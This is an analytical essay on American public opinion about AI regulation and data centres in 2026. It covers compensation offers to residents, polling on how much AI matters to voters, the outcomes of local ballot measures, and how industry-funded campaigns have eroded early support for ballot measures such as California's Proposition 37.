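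The median answer was $10,000. It was $25,000 for people with household incomes between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those with higher incomes. Another 22% of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million, which is effectively a refusal.

The Institute estimates that paying everyone $10,000 would cost $240 million in a median-sized county, which implies about 24,000 residents. Developers could afford that for a big enough project. E&E News reports that Amazon has pledged more than $20 billion for data centres in Pennsylvania, and the payments would be about 1% of that. They would also win a majority if 18% of residents already support the project and half of the remaining 82% accept the money, bringing support to 59%. In a county of 400,000 people, though, the same payments would cost $4 billion.

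People's responses to a hypothetical offer may not predict how they would respond to a real one. Some may have named a high price to say no, or as an opening bid. Real offers can also backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, and about half said yes. When the researchers added compensation of thousands of dollars a year, only about a quarter did. They attributed the drop to payment displacing a sense of civic duty. Few people support data centres to begin with, so there is less of that goodwill to lose.

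It takes much less money to lose existing support than to win new support. In POLITICO and Public First's January 2026 poll, support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 a month to energy bills. At $25 a month, 39% of people who had been open to a project still supported it, and 48% opposed it. At $50, opposition was almost 60%.

An extra $10 a month would take about 83 years to add up to the $10,000 that the median non-supporter wanted. The comparison is loose, because the POLITICO question was about losing supporters and the UVA question was about winning over everyone else. Still, it is consistent with the view of Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, who told E&E News that supporters of data centres feel less strongly than opponents. People also tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.

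Protecting people from higher bills may therefore be a better use of a developer's money than cash payments. Fernandez (2026), in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain,' survey says*, reports that three-quarters of respondents would be more supportive if developers offset their costs instead of raising them. An October poll reported by Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, found that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay for related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. The Rainey Center found net positive shifts of 33 points for grid upgrades and 28 points for local community benefits. Those figures come from asking people to judge how their own views had changed, an unreliable method the Center also used for its water argument.

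UVA researchers compared types of community investment by randomly assigning people to four conditions and measuring their opinions before and after, according to the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). This method is stronger than asking people to name a price or report how their own views changed, because it can measure how far an offer actually moves them. The overview does not include results on which type of investment people preferred.

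Northern Virginia provides some evidence about the effect of money people have actually received. Loudoun County credits data centre revenue for a cut in its property tax rate from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to Computing Infrastructure's *How to Rebrand Data Centers*. On a $600,000 house, the lower rate saves $2,040 a year, so five years of savings would exceed UVA's median price. Yet Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia are resisting new data centres after living with them for years.

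The lower tax rate may still have prevented stronger opposition. Many homeowners may not have noticed it, because rising house prices increase tax bills even as the rate falls, and homeowners receive no separate payment identified as coming from data centres. According to Sears and Funk, a benefit has to be both large and visible to change opinion.

Virginians have also turned against subsidising the industry. According to The Spokesman-Review, 61% of the state's voters supported tax breaks for data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs in a 2023 Post-Schar School poll, but only 37% did in a later one. In the later poll, 67% wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres. Voters can oppose tax breaks and still welcome data centres, but the fall in support suggests that promises of jobs have lost much of their appeal.

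### What people object to

Whether compensation works depends partly on which harms people expect. Respondents to the POLITICO poll named higher electricity prices and blackouts as the main drawbacks of data centres. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 59% would think of higher energy or water prices if a company proposed a data centre nearby, compared with 27% for jobs and 27% for tax revenue.

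The Harvard survey of November 2025 suggests that electricity prices only partly explain attitudes to data centres. People who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. But when Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, also accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the estimated link with prices fell by about half. The Salata Institute reports that quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, while Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) puts it at twice as important as electricity prices.

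Quality of life can cover almost anything, including noise, traffic and jobs, and people who already dislike a project will tend to say it would make the area worse. Some of the strong link between quality of life and support may therefore come from asking about the same feeling twice, and the link doesn't prove that improving the area would win support. It does suggest that a lower electricity bill alone is less likely to be enough.

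*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a later UVA study comparing data centres with other facilities that neighbours often resist. The researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within ten miles of home. People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and preferred the nuclear plant to the data centre.

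People expected data centres to bring fewer local benefits than any of the other facilities. The data centre was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance, from low for the local area to highest for the country. One in three people mentioned jobs when writing about the warehouse, always favourably. Only 15% mentioned jobs when writing about the data centre, and a fifth of those (roughly six people, with about 200 per facility) doubted that the jobs would come. People also rated data centre developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of developer, meaning the most likely to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead.

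The researchers concluded that people judge a warehouse on its own merits, but use a data centre to judge the whole AI industry. Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, quotes one of the researchers, Maura Austin, saying people are "channeling that resistance into data centers."

The experiment doesn't establish this. Random assignment shows that people like data centres less than warehouses, but the two differ in many ways, including how much water and power they use. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in March, 50% mentioned local resources, 22% quality of life and 20% living costs, while only 14% gave generally negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* also attributes the protests to practical grievances rather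 than anti-AI sentiment. In the Change Research experiment, mentioning AI barely changed opposition to local data centres.

Some evidence also supports the UVA reading. According to ITIF, the technology policy think tank, Public First found substantially less support for data centres in the United States than in other countries. Data centres need power and water everywhere, so something besides the buildings may explain the difference, although the United States also has more of them, which could increase opposition. Opponents may also give practical reasons because those are the ones a planning board will listen to.

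Personal experience doesn't seem to explain much of the opposition. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that living close to a data centre has little effect on opinion. Views on how data centres affect energy costs and jobs were also similar wherever people lived. In the POLITICO poll, 53% of people within a mile of a data centre would support another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. That could reflect familiarity, or city dwellers being more used to building work. Neither result fits the idea that most opponents were harmed by a data centre and want compensation.

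The most likely explanation is that distrust makes practical worries worse. A resident who thinks developers lie won't believe their figures on water or noise. Distrust also makes compensation worth less to her. If she thinks a developer has a 30% chance of keeping a promise to pay her $10,000, the promise is worth about $3,000 to her. The developer could make the same offer worth more by paying before construction or by signing an agreement that the county can enforce.

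If a resident's real objection is to AI, money may persuade her to accept a data centre without changing her views on AI policy. She could take the rebate and still vote for a candidate who wants to license AI models. Compensation therefore threatens local bans and data centre moratoriums much more than it threatens safety testing or licensing. Respondents in the UVA survey only had to give up their opposition to one data centre.

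### Growth and job losses

A stronger national economy might change opinion more than personal gains would. In 1981 the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet published evidence that Americans vote more on how they think the national economy is doing than on their own finances. By the same logic, an AI boom could win over people who gained nothing from it, but they would have to credit AI for the boom and believe that regulation would threaten it.

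So far, few people expect such a boom. In Annenberg's spring survey, 19% thought AI would have a positive effect on the economy over the next ten years and 38% a negative one. Heavy users also leaned negative, by 34% to 28%.

Many people distrust leaders who promise economic benefits from AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a survey of 2,716 Americans in March 2026. In it, 36% trust leaders in government and the technology industry when they say that AI's economic productivity will benefit everyone, and 56% don't. Only 26% trust such leaders when they say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 67% don't. The questions measure trust in the speakers as much as in the claims, and the firm also tests messages that help Democrats. People might respond differently if their own pay rose. But if the industry relies on forecasts of shared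 prosperity, it starts with a majority who distrust them.

Job losses could push opinion the other way. In the post excerpted by Marginal Revolution, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall put the threshold for a populist backlash at a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment that people blame on AI. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so that rise would put roughly 3.4 million more out of work.

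Unemployment has risen that much in past recessions, such as the one that began at the end of 2007. In a recession, however, politicians could blame banks, tariffs or each other instead of AI. Hall's condition therefore depends on what people blame for the job losses as well as on how many people are out of work.

That argument may be easy to win. In Blue Rose's March polling on job losses, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason. The first figure should not be higher, because it covers only one cause of job loss. Mentioning AI seems to have made respondents more worried about losing a job. If unemployment rose for other reasons, many people might still blame AI.

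AI could also do a lot of damage before it showed up in the unemployment rate. If companies hired fewer graduates without dismissing anyone, some graduates would stay in education or take worse jobs, and the rate might barely change. In the same polling, 79% were concerned that AI would reduce opportunities for young people.

Data centres are already being restricted without mass unemployment. Cole reports hundreds of bans across the country and an estimated $68 billion in blocked or stalled projects. Hall may still be right about national AI policy, where opponents have no building site to organise around, but his threshold is too high for local action.

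Job losses would probably harden opinion against AI companies, and for longer than the pessimistic speech did in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. It is less clear that people would respond by demanding limits on AI itself. In a March survey by Blue Rose about how government should protect Americans from AI job losses, 54% said it should make sure there were new jobs, 17% preferred direct income support and 15% wanted no intervention. On another question, 58% preferred helping displaced workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred giving the companies incentives to innovate.

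None of those options would stop or delay an AI system. The "American Stability Plan", which appears in a sample advertisement that Blue Rose presents as effective populist messaging, wouldn't either. The plan promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, with income protection up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and protection from losing a home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it, which would give the government a financial reason to sustain those profits.

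## How much AI matters to voters compared with other issues

A legislator deciding whether to back an AI law wants to know which side voters are on and whether any of them will still care on election day. Salience, or how much an issue matters to voters, is hard to measure. In 2026, the share of Americans for whom AI or data centres counted as important ranged from 1% to more than half, depending on how pollsters asked.

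### Naming a problem unprompted

Nearly every month, the polling firm Gallup phones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers record whatever people say, without offering a list of options, and Gallup later sorts the answers into categories. In July, the sample was 1,200 people, and the shares added up to 133% because some people named several problems (Gallup, 2026).

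Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of respondents named as the most important problem in both August and September 2026, and less than half a percent named in most earlier months of the year. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

Almost every issue gets a low percentage on the open question, because people name only what comes to mind at that moment. In September, healthcare got 3% and AI got 1%. When another pollster showed people a list that month and let them choose several priorities, healthcare got 38% and AI got 16%, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026). AI's share was therefore less than half of healthcare's on both measures, even though it was much higher when people chose from a list.

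When polls ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, some worry about AI ends up in other categories. A complaint that a data centre has raised electricity bills may count under the cost of living, and a fear that software will take jobs may count under unemployment. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005 that this question mixes up how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is right now. Much of the concern about AI is about what it might do later, so people could think AI very important and still name another problem.

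### Choosing between issues

Blue Rose Research, the data analyst David Shor's firm, has people compare issues directly, using a method called maxdiff (short for "maximum difference"). People see a few issues at a time and pick the most important, and in many versions the least important too, then repeat this with other sets. A statistical model can use thousands of these choices to score every issue, including those that hardly anyone would mention unprompted.

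In early 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, a figure Andrew Hall used to argue that concern was shallow. But it also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), from March, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues and found that it was still rising the fastest.

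Maxdiff can detect a rise that Gallup's question would miss, since moving from 0.2% to 0.4% of open answers doesn't change a rounded figure. But maxdiff averages over people. Suppose 10% of voters choose AI every time it appears in a pair, and the other 90% choose it 30% of the time. AI would be chosen in 37% of its pairs, the same share as if every voter chose it 37% of the time. The two electorates would produce the same ranking, though a politician would have much more to fear from the first.

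Asking people to choose issues from a list is simpler, but the result depends heavily on how many they may choose. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which one issue Congress should make a top priority, and then asked for a second choice.

| Survey | Task | AI | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Name any problem | 1% (all technology) | Government or poor leadership, 30% |
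| Navigator Research, May | Pick one issue from a list | 1% | Inflation, 16% |
| Navigator Research, May | First and second choices combined | 2% | Inflation, 30% |
| Boudreau, September | Pick several priorities from a list | 16% | Inflation, 60% |

The number of choices probably explains most of the gap between 2% and 16%, but not all of it, because the surveys covered different people in different months. Few people name AI as their first concern, but it is the fourth or fifth for a growing minority.

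### Asking what drove the vote

After the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Mills (2026) quotes the remark in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* but does not give the question's wording or the sample size. The figure is consistent with the May survey, but it deserves less weight than a published poll.

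CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the network's exit polls, but not the most important issue. This doesn't conflict with Cygnal's 1%, because people who rate each factor separately can call many of them major. When they have to say what drove their vote, data centres compete with every other issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

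People also don't know very well why they voted as they did, and many give whatever reason fits the candidate they already liked. An issue can drive votes only if voters see a difference between the candidates. Boudreau reports that in September, 19% of Americans thought Trump and Republicans in Congress were focused on AI, and 13% thought Democrats in Congress were. The 1% figure may be low partly because so few candidates gave voters a choice on AI.

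Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Brown won, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, gaining a net 262 state legislative seats by the first count, so he might have won without mentioning data centres.

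AI produced some of the widest agreement of any issue, despite coming at or near the bottom of voters' lists of priorities. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports a survey of 3,000 midterm voters, who chose between a "progressive" and a "conservative" position on 17 issues. More regulation to protect against AI's risks won by 48 points, and guardrails to stop data centres from raising energy costs won by 50, compared with 36 for the progressive position on healthcare. These margins overstate support, because Navigator is a progressive organisation that wrote both sides of each choice, and hardly anyone favours higher energy bills.

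### Forty contests out of forty-one

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, breaks them down:

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, some on large data centres only | 12 | Passed |
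| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements in favour | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning, land use or terms for a particular project | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Harwood was the exception, because the measure that failed there would have restricted development. Six local votes earlier in 2026 had also gone against data centres.

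How can an issue that drives 1% of votes win 40 contests out of 41? A vote for a candidate combines many issues, each with its own weight. Take an invented Ohio voter who gives inflation a weight of 0.50, immigration 0.45 and data centres 0.05. On a scale from −10 to +10, she prefers the Republican to the Democrat by 4 on inflation and by 6 on immigration, but on data centres the Republican is as bad as possible, at −10:

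(0.50 × 4) + (0.45 × 6) + (0.05 × −10) = +4.2

A hypothetical voter weighs inflation, immigration and data centres when choosing between candidates, and she votes Republican. Data centres would need about a third of the total weight to change her vote. On a ballot measure to ban the data centre, inflation and immigration no longer affect her choice, so she votes for the ban whether the issue's weight is 0.005, 0.05 or 0.5.

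The exit polls fit this account. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The 40 wins are better evidence than a poll because people cast real votes, and 31 of the results were binding. Of the 28 measures where a "yes" vote supported a limit or a statement of opposition, 27 passed, so the tendency of unsure voters to vote no doesn't fully explain the opponents' wins.

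But the tally overstates how much of the country has voted on the issue. Ohio held 21 of the contests, and four of those were rezoning questions in one city, Wilmington. Measures mostly reach the ballot where somebody is already angry about a project, while a town that wants a data centre has little reason to vote on one. People with no interest in the question could leave it blank. The tally also counts a win with 51% of the vote the same as a win with 80%. Trapnell reports that a statewide Bowling Green State University poll in October, which wasn't limited to towns with a dispute, found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

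### From buildings to AI models

These votes show that people will restrict part of the AI industry when they can vote on it directly. Supporters of both parties will probably do so. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the Mills webinar that he saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that passed restrictions. The votes are much weaker evidence that people support regulating AI itself.

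Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the November results to anger over pollution and utility costs, which a licensing law for AI models wouldn't lower. Opponents gave similar practical reasons in earlier polls.

Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, and the Virginia researchers concluded much the same from their comparison with warehouses and landfills. Buchanan heard something similar in focus groups, where people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. They may be right about the mood, but a vote against a data centre doesn't show legislators which AI rule the voter would accept.

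A town that bans a data centre gives up some tax revenue and construction work, but its residents can keep using the same chatbots, which run on computers elsewhere. A national rule that delayed new models would affect the product everywhere. Andrew Mamo, a campaign adviser to Democrats, warned in the same webinar against reading the opposition as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want economic development.

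The United States also has no national referendum, so a federal AI law would have to pass Congress, whose members voters choose on every issue at once. But roughly half the states let citizens put a proposed law to a statewide vote, so an AI safety measure could reach the ballot there even if only the people collecting signatures consider it a top priority. State ballots are therefore a more promising route than the issue rankings suggest, at least until the industry campaigns against a measure.

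### Opinion that politicians fear

V. O. Key, a founder of the study of public opinion, argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians respond to more than what voters care about today. He defined public opinion as "those opinions held by private persons which governments find it prudent to heed". Much of what politicians heed is latent opinion, so they have to guess how voters would react if an opponent or a disaster drew attention to an issue. Concern about AI could therefore influence them even while its salience is low.

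A senator might therefore see Gallup's 1% and still worry that a future advertisement will link her vote against AI testing to a later harm. According to R. Douglas Arnold's 1990 account, voters can punish her only if they notice a harm, trace it to something government did, and trace that action to her vote. If a bill dies in committee, there may be no recorded vote to trace. Fear of latent opinion therefore does more to stop legislators from openly voting down an AI law than to make them pass one.

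Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania may have made this kind of guess in 2026. According to Mamo, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but hadn't seen their private polling. Shapiro won his election, but Abbott still lost his.

Politicians also pay attention to issue publics, the small groups of people who care intensely about one subject. Philip Converse used the term in a 1964 essay. In 1990 the psychologist Jon Krosnick found that people who cared deeply about an issue gave it more weight when choosing a candidate. Most people care that much about only a few issues, if any.

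National rankings of issues are a poor way to find small groups of voters who care strongly about one issue. In September, abortion was the most important problem for 1% of Gallup's respondents and guns for less than half a percent, yet few American politicians would feel safe ignoring either side on those subjects. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin moves by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race. Voters who would have chosen the candidate who favours regulation anyway don't change the margin.

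Data centres already seem to have an issue public, a group of people who care strongly about the issue. Boudreau reports that strong opposition to a local data centre rose from 17% in December 2025 to 36% in September 2026, and Mahoney describes Black environmental organisers who had been fighting pollution for years before the November votes. There is less evidence of an issue public for licensing or testing AI models. In the petition experiment, many more people said they would sign something about AI than actually signed.

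### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that organised interests have an advantage when voters aren't paying attention. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter a great deal to company managers but little to most other people, and managers mostly got the ones they wanted, even where governments or investors wanted something different.

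In his account, managers won because they knew more than the politicians did. Legislators had little to gain from learning about takeover law, so they deferred to managers, who understood it. Reporters relied on managers too, and much of the work took place in informal committees where managers had seats. This advantage shrinks when the public starts to follow an issue, because a politician can then gain votes by opposing business.

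AI regulation offers many opportunities for quiet politics. If a bill requires "safety testing", somebody still has to decide which models it covers, what tests they must pass and who runs those tests. The public may follow the vote on the bill, but few people will follow a technical committee that spends two years debating a threshold. AI companies will have experts taking part throughout.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested the link between attention and policy more broadly in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). They estimated support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, such as abortion, health care and law enforcement, and compared it with the law. They distinguished responsive policy, where states with more support for a law are more likely to have it, from congruent policy, where a state does what its majority wants. If 60% of people in one state and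 75% in another want mandatory AI testing, and only the second state requires it, policy is responsive across the two states but not congruent in the first.

Lax and Phillips found that state policy was highly responsive to public opinion but matched what the majority wanted only 48% of the time, about as often as would happen by chance. Salience was one of the three largest influences on whether policy matched majority opinion, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. Their 2009 study of eight gay rights policies also found that opinion had much more influence on the more salient ones, and that even a clear supermajority was sometimes not enough to get a law passed. National support of 66% for more AI regulation therefore does not guarantee that such regulation will pass.

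Culpepper, Lax and Phillips all measured salience by newspaper coverage, and by that standard AI is already a salient issue, whatever Gallup's respondents name first. But companies will want to change particular clauses, and coverage of AI in general doesn't mean those clauses get covered. Most likely, the public debate over whether to regulate will put some real pressure on legislators to act, while what the rules require will be decided with little public attention.

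Causation may also run partly the other way. Newspapers write more about a policy when legislators are already fighting over it, so some of the link between attention and congruence could arise because politicians take up popular causes and reporters then cover the debate.

### The case for obscurity

Public attention can hurt a restrictive law's chances. When an issue becomes prominent, party leaders have more reason to take opposite sides, and their followers may go with them. In 2021 the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias used "Secret Congress" to describe the many bills that pass with votes from both parties because hardly anyone is paying attention. A modest AI law, such as a duty to report serious incidents, might have a better chance of passing that way than as a central issue in a presidential campaign.

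Low public attention can also protect a rule after it passes. Repealing it requires a new law, which takes votes and committee time, and politicians get little credit for removing a rule that voters have forgotten. Voters who don't care enough to defend the rule are also unlikely to campaign for its repeal.

This argument works best for rules that cost each company little. If a licensing system delayed a product worth billions, a handful of rich firms would keep lobbying, and low salience would mostly protect their efforts to weaken the system. They might not even need a repeal if they could get a weaker test or a smaller budget for the regulator.

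A law can be written so that changing it requires public attention. Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, passed a data centre ban by popular vote in June 2026, and a campaigner told Governing that future city councils could not overturn it, even if developers funded friendlier candidates. A developer would have to persuade the voters instead. Nobody seriously tried to do that in June. The measure had no formal opposition because the investment firm behind the proposed data centre had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign.

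## What a funded opposition campaign does to early support

Monterey Park's data centre ban had no organised opponent, which is unusual for a rule that would cost a company a lot of money. When an industry campaigns against a ballot measure, support often falls well below its level in the first polls. This is partly because people vote for a measure only if they believe that the problem is real, that the measure would help and that the cost is acceptable, so opponents only have to raise doubts about one of these.

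Suppose 85% of voters accept each of the three points, and that accepting one doesn't make a voter more likely to accept another. If voters support the rule only when they accept all three, support is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. If advertisements about the rule's cost then reduce the share of voters who accept that cost from 85% to 65%, support falls to about 47%, although people are just as worried about the problem as before.

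Voters who can't decide also tend to vote no, because that leaves things as they are. *Demanding Choices*, Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan's 1998 book on ballot measures, describes this habit. An opposition campaign can therefore gain votes by confusing people as well as by persuading them.

### Labels on genetically modified food

In November 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many foods made from genetically modified plants or animals. It began with a large lead:

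| Poll or result | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperdine University, mid-September | 67% | less than half as many |
| USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times, 17–23 September | 61% | 25% |
| Pepperdine, early October | 48% | 40% |
| USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times, late October | 44% | 42% |
| Pepperdine, 30 October | 39% | 51% |
| Result, 6 November | 48.6% | 51.4% |

The Pepperdine figures come from Truthout (2012) and the Los Angeles Times' *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds*, and the other figures come from California Healthline's *Voter Support for Prop. 37 Dropping, New Poll Finds*.

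Around the start of October, opponents of California's GMO labeling measure, funded by companies including Monsanto and PepsiCo, began to dominate television and radio. According to Canadian Cattlemen's *Ad blitz pummels support for California GMO labeling* (2012), their ads portrayed the measure as arbitrary rules that would lead to frivolous lawsuits and higher food prices. Opponents also mocked its exemptions, under which soy milk would have needed a label but cow's milk would not. Voters could accept these criticisms and still want to know what was in their food. The opposition raised about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters did.

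Nobody can be sure how much of the fall the advertising caused, because there was no comparable group of California voters who weren't exposed to it. Several large newspapers also opposed the measure. But the timing is consistent with the advertising having reduced support, and so are the results of an experiment by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk. *Prop 37 Appears to Be Losing Support* (Lusk, 2012) reported that people in his study reacted much more to negative advertisements than to positive ones, and that their support depended on how much they expected labels to cost.

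The last Pepperdine poll probably exaggerated the collapse, because nearly all of the roughly 10% who were undecided would have had to vote yes to produce the final result. The late October USC poll fits the result better if the 14% who took no side split about two to one against the measure, as the theory about undecided voters would predict.

The labelling campaign also lost narrowly in Washington in 2013, with 48.9% of the vote, and in Oregon in 2014, by 837 votes out of 1.5 million. In Oregon polls between June and late October, support fell from 51% to 44%, while opposition rose from 14% to 43%. Most of the rise in opposition matched a fall in the share of undecided voters. In California, that share had hardly changed, so the net movement was from support to opposition.

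Unions, like industry, have attacked a measure's drafting. Proposition 32, also on California's 2012 ballot, would have restricted political money from unions and companies. Unions ran radio advertisements calling it deceptive and full of special exemptions for business. Support fell by nearly ten points in less than two months, to 53%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll finds support slipping for Proposition 32* (2012), and the measure lost in November.

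### Car repairs and app drivers

Massachusetts voters approved Question 1 with 75% of the vote in 2020, although carmakers had spent heavily to defeat it. The measure required manufacturers to give owners and independent garages access to the repair data that newer cars transmit wirelessly. Carmakers warned that criminals could use the data to track people, and one advertisement showed a woman being followed in a car park.

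In November 2020, Californians approved Proposition 22, which Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies had written to exempt themselves from a 2019 state law that could have forced them to treat their drivers as employees. Proposition 22 kept the drivers as contractors, gave them some guaranteed earnings and health payments, and required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature for most amendments. In a University of California, Berkeley poll that September, 39% were in favour, 36% were against and 25% were undecided. The measure passed with almost 59% of the vote.

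| Measure | Money for | Money against | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 37, food labels | about $9 million | about $46 million | 48.6% |
| Question 1, car repair data | about $25 million | about $26 million | 75% |
| Proposition 22, app drivers | over $200 million | about $20 million | 58.6% |

The most obvious difference is that the Massachusetts campaign could answer the advertisements against it. Parts retailers and independent garages stood to gain from the rule, so they funded the campaign. Food labels had no comparably rich beneficiaries. Chong and Druckman found in experiments that strong frames on opposite sides tend to cancel out.

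Massachusetts voters also knew the subject. They had passed an earlier car repair measure in 2012 by more than four to one, and most drivers understand the benefit of choosing their own mechanic. Three contests are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from that of campaign spending. After the measure passed, carmakers sued, and the state's attorney general didn't begin enforcing the law until June 2023.

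The passage of Proposition 22 seems to contradict the idea that unsure voters say no. Elisabeth Gerber's 1999 book *The Populist Paradox* had found that business groups were far better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. But Uber and Lyft had threatened to suspend service in California if they had to treat drivers as employees, so voters could expect a yes vote to keep a familiar service running, even though it changed the law. If a state passed a strict AI law, AI companies could try the same thing by proposing a milder replacement with some popular protections and warning that people would otherwise lose their chatbots.

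Comparing spending with results can't show whether campaigns change votes, since donors may give more when a contest is close. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton avoided this problem in a 2015 study. An Oregon advocacy group mailed a guide to ballot measures to randomly chosen precincts, and the guide shifted votes both for and against measures. A funded campaign can therefore help pass a new rule as well as defeat one.

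### How much campaign messages persuade

Campaigning helps candidates much less than the defeat of Proposition 37 might suggest. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidates people chose in American general elections. Contact long before election day sometimes had an immediate effect, but it faded. The exceptions included primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

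Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on 34,000 people. They reported in 2020 that seeing one advertisement changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small regardless of who paid for the advertisement or who watched it.

The effects of television advertising can also wear off quickly. In 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let researchers randomise where and when his campaign ran about $2 million of early advertisements. The advertisements raised his support substantially in the week they ran, but most of the gain had gone a week or two later. The effects of the speeches about AI that Battiston and colleagues tested seem to have faded too.

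Advertising would probably sway voters more on an AI law than in a presidential election, but less than it did on Proposition 37, California's 2012 measure to label genetically modified food. How much more or less would depend on how firmly party leaders took sides. The effect of ads fades, but that matters little to an opponent who can afford to advertise until the last day, as the food companies opposing Proposition 37 could.

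### The AI industry's money in 2026

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

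Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Its network favours stronger safeguards and has substantial funding from Anthropic, some of which Anthropic has barred from use in elections. Other groups on the same side include You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That total excludes state races, in which Meta funded its own committees. Most of the money went into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

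More than two-fifths of the primary money was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. An early advertisement against him attacked state laws like the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork", according to Michigan Public. This was an argument about how the laws were drafted, much like the arguments against Proposition 37.

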